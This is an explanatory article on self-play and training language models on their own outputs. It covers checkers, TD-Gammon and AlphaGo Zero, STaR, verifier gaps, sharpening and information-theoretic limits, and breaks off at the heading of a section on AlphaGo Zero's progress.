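# Self-play and training on a model's own outputs as routes to superhuman reasoning

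## What self-play and bootstrapping are

In self-play, copies of a computer program take every role in a game or task, and the program learns from the outcome. Bootstrapping is a related, looser method in which a model trains on its own outputs after some procedure has selected or improved them. The earliest examples were game programs. A checkers program played against itself in the 1950s, and a backgammon program came close to the world's best players in the early 1990s. In 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and passed human level. More recently, researchers have applied the same ideas to language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer.

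A system can learn something new from training data it makes itself, roughly because a computer can work out things that it cannot produce at once. It can play a game to the end and see who won, or run a piece of code and see what it prints. Training then changes the system so that it gets there with less work next time. This seems to conflict with classical information theory, in which a deterministic computation cannot add information to its input. But Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, had only the rules of the game and a training procedure, both short to describe, and the result was a large network that plays better than people do.

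### Policies, rewards and checkers

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the outputs move closer to some target. If the outputs are probabilities for what to do next, they are called a policy. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.

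A language model is also a policy, with tokens (often fragments of words) in place of moves. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The computer draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different texts on different tries. A model's sampled reasoning is the working it writes out in this way before it gives an answer.

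Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. In the basic scheme described in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995), the learner observes an input, produces an action and receives a reward, a single number that indicates how good the action was. No teacher supplies the right action. Often the reward comes only at the end of a game or a long proof, and the method then has to divide credit and blame among all the earlier steps.

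The reward can come from an external checker, which is anything outside the model that determines whether an answer is right. Examples include the rules of a game, an interpreter that runs code, and a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify a mathematical proof. A list of known answers is a less thorough check because it tests only the final answer and not the reasoning that led to it. Some methods instead use the model's own judgement as the reward, so nothing outside the model confirms that the rewarded answers are right.

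### The loop in three steps

All the methods repeat the same three steps. The system generates games or answers with its current policy. Something judges them or improves on them. Training moves the policy toward the better ones, and the next round starts with the new policy.

Most of the difficulty is in the middle step, because without it the model would only imitate itself. This step can be a judgment of right or wrong, or an improvement step, a procedure that produces better output than the policy does alone. For example, AlphaGo Zero searches through possible continuations before each move and later trains its network to match the moves the search selected. This alternation between improvement and imitation is called expert iteration.

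Backgammon shows the loop in a simple form. TD-Gammon, Tesauro's program, is a neural network that estimates the outcome of a position. To generate a game, the network plays both sides: after each roll of the dice it scores every position that a legal move could reach, and the program picks the move with the best expected outcome. At the start the weights are random and so is the play, and a game can last several thousand moves where human players need 50 or 60. The rules determine who won. For the training step, write $Y_t$ for the network's estimate at move $t$ and $w$ for its weights. After each move the program applies

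$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

The bracket holds the difference between two successive estimates, and $\alpha$ is a small constant that sets the step size. The sum carries the correction back to earlier positions, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how fast it fades. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$, which is the only time the update uses a known outcome instead of an estimate. Over many games, the effect of these results spreads backward from positions near the end to the positions that lead to them.

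In STaR, a method from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), a language model first sees a handful of worked examples and then writes reasoning and an answer for every problem in a large set. Suppose one problem is to find how many pens a school has left after buying 14 boxes of 12 and giving away 30. If the model writes that 14 × 12 is 168 and that 168 − 30 is 138, its answer matches the known one, and the researchers add the whole text to the training data. If it gets the multiplication wrong and ends with 128, they discard the text. They train the model on the texts they kept, let the new model attempt the problems again, and continue until performance levels off. The judging is cruder than in backgammon. STaR assumes that reasoning which reaches the right answer is better reasoning, but that holds only on average, since a blind guess on a multiple-choice question with five options is right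 one time in five.

In both examples, judging a result takes much less skill than producing a good one. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) base their account on this gap in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They argue that in many tasks, setting a problem and checking an answer are substantially easier than solving the problem, so a model of modest ability can supervise the training of a better solver. They add that the gap can be too wide, because a task far beyond the solver's ability is effectively noise to it, and it learns nothing from training on noise.

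### Kinds of self-play

In symmetric self-play, two copies of a program compete at the same game, and one side's win is the other's loss. The opponent improves as the player does, so the challenge automatically stays at about the right level.

The oldest well-known case is the checkers program that Arthur Samuel (1959) described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as mobility. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move; the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed for the game and copied Alpha's if Alpha won. Samuel recognised that the only available measure of Alpha's play was the same scoring formula that the process was meant to improve. He addressed this with look-ahead. A score calculated several moves later is more reliable than one calculated now,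 so the program adjusted the present score toward the later one. He also fixed one term, the advantage in pieces, by hand. Without it, he noted, the program could have met its own standard by counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes and has nothing to do with good play. After 28 games the program was, by one description, "a better-than-average player", but a later version in Samuel's follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, still could not outplay checkers masters. Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, went much further. Given only the raw board as input, it played 200,000 games against itself and matched Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. A later version with hand-made features finished a 40-game session one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion. TD-Gammon also changed how people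 play. For three decades experts had played one standard move for certain opening rolls, but the program rated another move higher, and within a few years the old move had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

TD-Gammon's best result depended on the features as well as self-play, and Tesauro also partly credits the dice. Dice lead to more varied positions and help ensure that every game ends. Without that variety, a program may see only a narrow range of positions and develop a terrible strategy that works only against itself. Researchers had already seen this happen in checkers and Go.

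Proposer-solver self-play, also called asymmetric self-play, gives the two copies different jobs. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, introduced it for simulated environments such as mazes. One copy, Alice, takes some actions, for example turning a key and switching off a light. The other, Bob, must then undo them or repeat them. If Alice takes time $t_A$ and Bob takes time $t_B$, the rewards are

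$$R_B = -\gamma\, t_B, \qquad R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A)$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. Bob gains by being quick. Alice gains when Bob is slow but pays for its own time, so its best choice is the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. In a test on a corridor of 25 positions, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first and then held Bob back, because it never set a long walk. An Alice that learned began with easy tasks and made them harder as Bob improved.

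Alice has to perform a task before setting it, which is good evidence that the task is possible, whereas a language model can write a question without showing that it can be answered. Systems that use language models to both propose and solve problems therefore often need to check the problem as well as the answer. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), for example, the proposer writes a short program with an input, and a computer runs the program to find the answer that the solver has to predict.

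Bootstrapping on a fixed set of problems, as in STaR, is the simplest arrangement, with no opponent or proposer. The reward is in effect 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a problem that the model never solves contributes nothing to training. Zelikman and colleagues found that the model eventually stops solving new problems for this reason. They got further by showing the model the correct answer to a failed problem and having it write reasoning that leads there, which requires that someone already knows the answer.

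Authors divide these methods differently. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity*, separate single models that refine themselves from proposer-solver pairs, and group competitive games with other multi-agent systems in a third class. "Self-improvement" is a much broader term. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) applies it to any system that turns experience into lasting changes to itself, including changes to the software around the model and, in the strongest form, to the procedure that makes the changes. In self-play and bootstrapping, training changes the model's weights, while people design the training loop.

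### Reading the results

A system is superhuman on a stated test if it does better than the best people do. Samuel wrote that a program could learn to play better checkers than its own programmer, which is a much lower standard. TD-Gammon lost to Robertie by one point, which put it about level with the best people at the game as a whole. Kit Woolsey, then one of the top players, thought its judgement of complicated positions was far better than his own and its technique in some simple endings was worse. So a program can be better than the best players at one part of a game and worse at another, and a single overall result will not show this.

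The usual measure of playing strength in games is the Elo rating, which uses results between players to place them on one scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75 percent. AlphaZero's 64–36 result against the chess program Stockfish corresponds to a gap of 100 points, according to *truth from zero* (2017), a blog post about that match. A rating is relative to the opponents a program has met, so a high rating does not guarantee good play against a very different kind of opponent.

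Researchers often report language model results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10 percent and a pass@8 of about 57 percent. A rise in pass@1 after self-training may only mean that the model now reliably gives an answer it could already reach in a few tries.

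Comparisons between models need the same care. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-weight model, after 200 rounds of self-play, solved more theorems from a set of about 3,300 than a related 671-billion-weight model did with four attempts at each (pass@4). The smaller model had attempted the same theorems in every round of its training, along with simpler problems that a copy of the model wrote to lead up to the unsolved ones.

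## What theory says about learning from one's own output

An old proof shows that a policy can improve by learning from its own results, as long as the evaluation of those results is accurate. The method, policy iteration, alternates two steps. The evaluation step calculates how well the current policy does from every state, such as a board position or the text written so far. The improvement step then changes the policy to take the action with the best evaluation in each state. Self-play programs and self-trained language models both approximate this method, and both can go wrong when the evaluation is inaccurate.

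### Policy iteration

Write $V_\pi(s)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ collects on average from state $s$ onward, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ for the average if it takes action $a$ in that state and follows $\pi$ from then on. The improved policy takes the action with the highest such average:

$$\pi'(s) = \arg\max_a Q_\pi(s,a)$$

The policy improvement theorem states that $V_{\pi'}(s) \ge V_\pi(s)$ in every state, with a strict gain somewhere unless $\pi$ was already optimal.

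Suppose a driver always turns left at a junction and gets home in 10 minutes. Turning right leads to a square in one minute, and the driver's usual route home from the square takes 6. Turning right saves 3 minutes, even if the usual route from the square is a poor one. The proof repeats this step. Using the new policy for one move and the old policy afterwards is never worse than using the old policy throughout, because the new move is the best one given that continuation. Using the new policy for two moves is never worse than using it for one, and so on until it makes every move. With finitely many states and actions there are only finitely many policies, so repeated improvement ends at an optimal one.

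The proof needs exact values for every state, and interesting problems have too many states for that (backgammon has about $10^{20}$). Programs estimate the values instead, and a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate will tend to take actions whose values are overestimated. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value, the resulting policy falls short of the optimum by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$, a number below 1, is the weight given to a reward one step later. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the limit is 198 times $\varepsilon$, so small errors can add up to a large loss over a long sequence of actions.

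Go programs stay fairly close to the theorem because they use Monte Carlo tree search to look ahead from each position, which usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Language models mostly lack an equivalent. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, contrasts this search, which supplies a better action to imitate at every move, with ordinary reinforcement learning on a language model, which has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer.

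### What self-play guarantees in games

Policy iteration assumes a fixed environment. In self-play, the environment includes the opponent, which changes whenever the player does, so beating the previous version does not prove that the player has improved in general. For example, a rock-paper-scissors program that learns only to beat its latest version will cycle through the three moves.

Two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, allow a stronger result. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains that sound self-play algorithms converge in such games to a minimax equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. If the game is balanced, a player that has reached equilibrium will not lose on average to any opponent. Such a player averages zero against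 a copy of itself, and an opponent that switches to another strategy cannot average more than zero. Because the opponent's losses are the player's gains, the player averages zero or more.

The guarantee does not cover winning by as much as possible against a weak opponent. It also requires that one player's loss be the other's gain, so it no longer applies once the players have interests in common. For example, two cars that meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Two copies of a program might settle on the left and never crash. But the program would crash every time on a road where everyone else keeps right, and more practice against itself would not help, because both sides work equally well under the rules of the game.

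This is why, according to the Diplomacy paper, self-play alone no longer guarantees good results with human partners, even with unlimited computation and memory. Diplomacy is a board game of shifting alliances, and in the "no-press" version the players cannot exchange messages. Earlier programs that learned it purely by self-play did poorly with people, as did programs trained that way in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The researchers got much better results by steering self-play toward human ways of playing. In a tournament with people, two versions of their program had the two highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games.

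Proposer-solver self-play is not zero-sum. In Sukhbaatar and colleagues' scheme, Alice sets tasks and Bob performs them. Whenever Bob is slower than Alice, their rewards add up to $-\gamma t_A$, where $t_A$ is the time Alice takes and $\gamma$ is a positive scaling factor. Both copies can therefore benefit from shorter tasks, and the minimax guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not apply. Language adds a further problem because words get their meaning from convention, so two copies of a model could agree on answers that nobody else would accept.

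### Generating and checking

In most self-training of language models, judging finished answers takes the place of policy evaluation. Whether this works depends on how much better the judge is at recognising a good answer than the model is at producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this difference into a quantity they could measure. Let $J(f)$ be the average score of model $f$'s answers on a task. A verifier $g$, which may be the same model with a different prompt, rates the answers, and the researchers discard those with low ratings. The generation-verification gap is the improvement in the average score:

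$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f \text{ after filtering by } g) - J(f)$$

A model trained on the kept answers improves by at least this gap, minus whatever the training fails to reproduce. Training therefore produces a gain only if the answers vary in quality, the verifier favours the better ones, and the new model closely matches the filtered set.

Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are correct, and that a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 18 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 69% of the kept answers are correct, a gain of 49 percentage points. The same checker helps much less on hard problems. If only 2% of the answers are correct, filtering raises that share to only about 16%. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate doesn't change the share of correct answers, and repeated training on unselected output can make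 a model worse (model collapse).

Whether another round of filtering helps depends on whether the checker's mistakes are random or systematic. If they are random, a model that is now right 69% of the time reaches about 95% after another round. If the checker always accepts the same wrong answers, accuracy stays at 69%, because the new model produces only answers that pass and the filter removes nothing. A model that checks its own work is probably closer to the systematic case, since the misunderstanding that led to a wrong answer can also lead the model to accept it.

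Song and colleagues measured the gap for base models (models not yet trained as assistants) with half a billion to 72 billion weights, sampling 128 answers per question. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had almost no gap, although they got some answers right. Medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. With some ways of checking, the gap relative to the room left for improvement also grew with pretraining computation.

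The results varied a great deal by task. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering its answers changed accuracy by less than one point. A model either remembers such a fact or doesn't, so asking it to check adds little. On small 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, filtering helped only the largest models. It raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-weight Qwen-2 model from about 9% to 26%, while the 7-billion-weight version gained nothing. Solutions to large sudoku puzzles are far easier to verify than to find, but a model can benefit from this only if it is able to do the checking. Song and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained far more checking of mathematics than of sudoku.

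They also repeated the loop on school mathematics, with models of 7 to 72 billion weights. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate regardless of model size. The models became more likely to find a correct answer within a few attempts but less likely to find one within many, so they had lost some correct answers they could previously reach. Some of the apparent progress was also just better formatting. Two models scored higher after the first round than the filtered answers they had trained on, because they had learned to put answers in the format the test required.

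### Voting and sharpening

A model can also select answers without checking them, by taking a vote among its own samples. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability $p$. The majority of three independent samples is right with probability

$$p' = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If training makes the model match the majority and the procedure repeats, a starting $p$ of 0.60 rises to 0.65, 0.72 and 0.80, while a starting $p$ of 0.40 falls to 0.35, 0.28 and 0.20. The formula leaves $p = 0.5$ unchanged and moves higher values toward 1 and lower values toward 0. With more than two possible answers and enough samples, the right answer only has to be the most common one, so it can win with much less than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered.

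Average accuracy on a benchmark can rise even as the model gets worse on some questions. In a hypothetical test, a model starts with a 0.60 probability of answering correctly on 70% of the questions and 0.40 on the rest. After three rounds of voting and training, its average accuracy has risen from 54% to 62%, but the chance that at least one of three attempts is right has fallen from 89% to 84%. This chance falls because the model has become more confidently wrong on the questions it initially got wrong more often than right. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, though the cause may be different.

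In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) define sharpening as any training that concentrates a model on the answers it already ranks highest. The ranking can come from votes, the model's own judgement, or the probability the model assigns to a complete answer. They analyse the last of these in detail because it is the easiest to treat mathematically.

A language model can need training to give its own most probable answer because it picks one token at a time. Suppose a model starts its answer with word A 60% of the time and with word B 40% of the time. After A there are ten equally likely ways to finish, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B the model finishes in one particular way 90% of the time, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Taking the most likely word at each step leads to A and a 6% answer. The model can easily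 calculate the probability of any given answer, but finding the most probable long answer can be computationally intractable for it in the worst case, so here too checking is easier than generating.

The simplest sharpening procedure samples many answers to each question, keeps the most probable one, and trains the model to produce it directly. Huang and colleagues first tested selection without training, on seven models and six tasks with 50 samples per question. Selection often did better than taking the most likely token at each step. They then trained some of the models on the selected answers and found that this could build much of the benefit into the model.

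In their theory, the number of samples the method needs grows at least in proportion to the average of $1/\pi(y^*\mid x)$, where $\pi(y^*\mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gives to its top-ranked answer on question $x$. If the top answer comes up one time in a thousand, the method needs on the order of a thousand samples per question, and an answer that the model practically never produces is out of reach. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid this requirement in some cases, when the models under consideration have enough structure that one answer gives information about others.

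Even then, sharpening only finds the answer that the model ranks highest, which may be wrong. In one of their tests, on competition mathematics, a small model's correct answers tended to have higher probability than its incorrect ones. The method depends on this, and where it is false, the outcome is the same as in the 0.40 case.

### Whether a closed loop can add information

The objection from information theory has an exact form. Let $W$ be something about the world, $X$ the data a model has learned from, and $Y$ anything that someone computes from $X$. The data-processing inequality states that

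$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. However long a model trains on its own output, then, it cannot end up with more information about the world than it started with. Huang and colleagues accept this. Their reply is that self-improvement brings out knowledge which the model already has but cannot easily use.

The number 8,051 illustrates the difference. It is the product of two primes and determines them, so in the information-theoretic sense, anyone who has the number also has the primes. Most people would need some time to find 83 and 97, but someone who has already found them and remembers the result can answer immediately. The inequality does not capture this difference because it places no limit on how much computation the observer can do.

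Finzi and colleagues put such a limit into the definition. For a set of data $X$, they consider every program that can predict the data within a time limit $T$, and take the program $P^*$ that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is what remains unpredictable when using it. The length of $P^*$ is the "epiplexity" of the data, which measures how much structure a learner with that much time can find in the data. Ordinary computation can increase epiplexity.

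One test of this idea used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Language models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Rule 15 gives a simple repeating pattern, so the models learned the task quickly and there was little to learn. They made no progress on rule 30, whose results were effectively random to them. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly and learned much more structure than on either of the other rules. All three rules are about equally short. A short program can therefore generate data with a lot to learn from, but how much there is to learn depends largely on which program is chosen.

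The direction of a task also affects how much a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written as a list of moves followed by the final position, and on the same games with the position first. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but recovering the moves from the position is harder. With enough computation, models trained in the harder order learned more structure from the same games. Some self-play systems similarly have a solver work backwards from a program's output.

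So the information objection holds for some kinds of knowledge but fails as a general argument against self-training. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, and axioms determine which theorems follow from them, so a closed loop with enough computation could in principle find either. But a model's weights don't determine the result of an election held after its training ended. The trivia results of Song and colleagues are consistent with this distinction.

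### The analogy with Go

A Go program surpassed people without learning from human games, and this result is often why people hope that self-play might let a language model surpass people at reasoning without human answers. Self-play in Go depends on exact rules, a simulator that can continue from any position, a final score, and an opponent of equal strength.

Even in Go, making the score exact took some work. Human players finish a game by agreeing that it is over and which stones are dead. Go programs use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which, as Jang explains in the interview, let a computer score the game without any such agreement. The table compares several kinds of language task on the same points.

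| Task | Exact rules | Simulator | Final score | Opponent of equal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a copy of the program |
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes, the proof checker | Yes, for a finished proof | No |
| Programming | Yes, for the language | Yes, running the code | Partly, since tests can miss errors | No |
| Mathematics in ordinary prose | Only in part | No | Only if someone has the answer | No |
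| Reading comprehension | No | No | Only from human answers or a model's judgement | No |

Formal proof and programming come closest, but they lack an opponent that keeps pace with the learner. A proof checker does not produce harder theorems when the prover improves, so a proposer has to produce them.

Reading comprehension is at the other end, because no program can run a story to find out why a character lied. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) contrasts game and robotics research, where a simulator can usually put the learner in any state, with language models, which depend on prompts that mostly come from people. A computer can resume a text from any point, but the continuation has no consequences that would show whether it was right. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on self-play in artificial environments, adds that rewards in language are sparse and the environment is open-ended.

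None of this shows that a task needs all four. STaR made progress with only a list of problems and their answers. But a task that lacks some of the four loses the corresponding guarantees, and experiments have to determine whether self-training works there.

### The case for experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, make the best-known case for optimism in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but probably cannot go far beyond them, and that a learner will outgrow any fixed method of producing synthetic data. They say the data must improve as the learner does, which happens when a system learns from the results of its own actions.

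Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker, and became the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence for learning from experience in formal mathematics, which shares most of Go's relevant features, but weaker evidence for tasks without a checker.

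Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier game-playing systems did not progress from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. They propose using what they call grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment such as exam results, a patient's resting heart rate, or the measured strength of a new material. They prefer these to ratings by human experts, because an expert who judges an action in advance may reject a good idea that nobody has tried. They suggest that a system trained on the expert opinions of a thousand years ago would have inherited the errors of the time, which only contact with the world could have corrected.

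Such signals bring in outside information, so the data-processing inequality is not an obstacle, but they are slower and noisier than the result of a game of Go. A program can play millions of games, while a health assistant may need months to find out whether its advice worked, and it could improve a measurement without improving anyone's health. Silver and Sutton propose letting users correct the reward as the system learns, and think a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of autonomous learning. The system they recommend would therefore learn from outside feedback as well as its own output.

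### Self-play or curriculum

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about the analogy itself in *Position*, the slides for their paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Under the heading "Not Real Self-Play", they say that language models which set and solve their own problems are not in a zero-sum game and have no Nash equilibrium. They compare the process to curriculum learning, in which a learner works through tasks of suitable difficulty. Taken literally, their claim about equilibrium is too strong, since every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may choose at random, but the process does lack an equilibrium that protects a player against every opponent.

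Training with a proposer and a solver is often compared to a curriculum. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) puts several proposer-solver systems into a single framework in which the proposer generates a curriculum for the solver. In many of these systems, the proposer receives the highest reward when the solver succeeds about half the time.

Some self-play methods can also be formally analyzed as games. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) does this for self-play fine-tuning, which it treats as a game between the language model and a reward function built from the model and its earlier versions. The reward function is optimized to distinguish the model's output from the examples the model is meant to imitate, while the model is optimized to make them indistinguishable. The game ends when the model matches its examples, so this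 analysis gives no reason to expect the model to surpass them.

In the ICML paper, Liu and colleagues argue that a good curriculum is not enough. A proposer can keep making problems harder, for example by lengthening the calculations, without changing the underlying pattern, which leaves the solver with nothing new to learn. They want the amount of learnable structure in the data, which they measure as epiplexity, to increase each round. To achieve this, they recommend using the improved solver to improve the proposer and the verifier, giving the model more capacity as training goes on, and letting it look for outside material that suits its current level.

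Liu and colleagues tested the diagnosis on a coding task in which the solver had to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits given inputs and outputs. Writing the program offered the most learnable structure. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the measured amount of this structure rose and fell sharply rather than growing steadily, while the solver became weaker and the proposer's problems became less varied. The experiments were small and tested the diagnosis more than the three remedies. They also note that epiplexity is a new measure that has not been widely validated, and that some of the structure it counts may not help with the task.

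## How self-play in Go passed human play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and whoever surrounds more of the board wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. A program has to pick a few moves worth considering and judge positions without playing them to the end. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned how to pick moves by studying human games and how to judge positions by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned both from self-play alone and became far stronger.

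### AlphaGo's human start

Silver, Huang and colleagues trained AlphaGo in stages (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). First, a network learned to predict the moves of strong players on KGS, an online Go server, from 29.4 million positions in 160,000 games. It picked the human move 57% of the time on positions it had not seen. A copy of this network then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. After a day of self-play, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network.

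A separate network learned to predict the winner from a given position. When the researchers trained it on the human games, it memorised them, and its average squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen but 0.37 on new ones. The human games were too few and too repetitive for this purpose, but the program could generate as many new games as necessary. The researchers therefore trained the network on 30 million self-play positions instead, each from a different game, and its error was then nearly the same on positions it had seen (0.226) as on new ones (0.234).

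AlphaGo chose moves by combining these networks with a search through possible continuations. The search worked better with move suggestions from the network that had only imitated people than with those from the stronger self-play network, so the finished program still relied partly on human play. Silver and colleagues suspected that the imitation network worked better because people choose a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

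AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in a formal match, though Fan Hui won two of five faster informal games. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016.

The best-known move of that match was move 37 in the second game. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators first thought it was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. So although the program had started from human games, it probably chose the move because of its search and position estimates rather than imitation.

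### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

AlphaGo Zero uses one network where AlphaGo used two. The network takes as input the stones in the current position and the seven before it, plus the colour to play. It outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the game's result, from −1 (the player to move loses) to 1 (that player wins).

Before each move, AlphaGo Zero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and mostly explores the branches that look best so far. Earlier Go programs evaluated positions in the tree by playing fast, partly random games from them to the end. AlphaGo Zero instead uses its neural network's estimate of who will win.

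During training, each search runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds it to the tree. The program then passes the value back along the path, adding one visit to each move and updating the move's average value. The value changes sign at each step because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

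At each position in the tree, the simulation takes the move with the highest total of $Q(a) + U(a)$. Here $Q(a)$ is the average value found after move $a$ so far, and $U(a)$ is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

$$U(a) = c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

The prior $P(a)$ is the network's original probability for the move, $N(a)$ is the number of visits so far, and $c$ is a constant that sets how widely the search explores.

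Take a position with three reasonable moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let $c$ be 1, and suppose that the average values turn out to be 0.10, 0.19 and 0.18. After 50, 30 and 20 visits, in line with the priors, the bonuses are all about 0.10, so the average values decide and the next simulation goes to B. Each further visit to B reduces its bonus, and after a while A or C gets a turn. By the end of 1,600 simulations, the visits might be 200, 1,000 and 400. All three totals are then about 0.20, so the search has no strong reason to favour any of them. The network initially preferred A, but the search has visited B five times as often. (In a real search the average values also change as the tree gets deeper.)

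The program turns the visits into probabilities:

$$\pi_a = \frac{N(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 1$, these probabilities are each move's share of the visits, here 0.125, 0.625 and 0.25. AlphaGo Zero uses them to pick the first 30 moves of each training game at random. After that it lowers $\tau$ almost to zero, so it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the priors at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search occasionally tries moves to which the network gave low priors. This randomness provides some of the variety that dice provide in backgammon.

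### How the network learns from the search

When a game ends, the rules determine the result $z$, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. For every position in the game, the program stores the search probabilities $\pi$ and the result from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss:

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + \beta\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

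The first term compares the predicted result with the actual one. The second, called the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The last slightly penalises large weights to help prevent memorisation.

In the example, the cross-entropy before training is

$$-(0.125\log 0.5 + 0.625\log 0.3 + 0.25\log 0.2) \approx 1.24$$

If the network learned to give exactly 0.125, 0.625 and 0.25, this term would fall to 0.90, its minimum, which is above zero because the search did not settle on a single move. Training pushes each move's score, before the scores are converted to probabilities, in proportion to the difference between the network's probability and the target. The push is 0.375 downward for A, 0.325 upward for B and 0.05 upward for C. Suppose the network's value for the position was 0.2 and the player went on to win. The value term is then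 $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$, and training raises the estimate. Each update averages over 2,048 positions, so a single position has a small effect.

The next search in a similar position starts with a higher prior for B, so it wastes fewer simulations on A and can look further ahead along better lines. This produces a better target for the next round. Silver and colleagues describe this process as an approximate form of policy iteration, in which the search improves the policy and the results of finished games evaluate it. Early in training, the search helps little because the values it relies on are close to random. The first reliable signal comes from the final scores, as in TD-Gammon.

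After every 1,000 training updates, the program tests the new network in 400 games against the best one so far. The new network replaces the best one only if it wins more than 55% of them. A network of equal strength would pass by luck about 2% of the time. The best network then generates the next games, and training uses the most recent 500,000 games.

### From random moves to superhuman play

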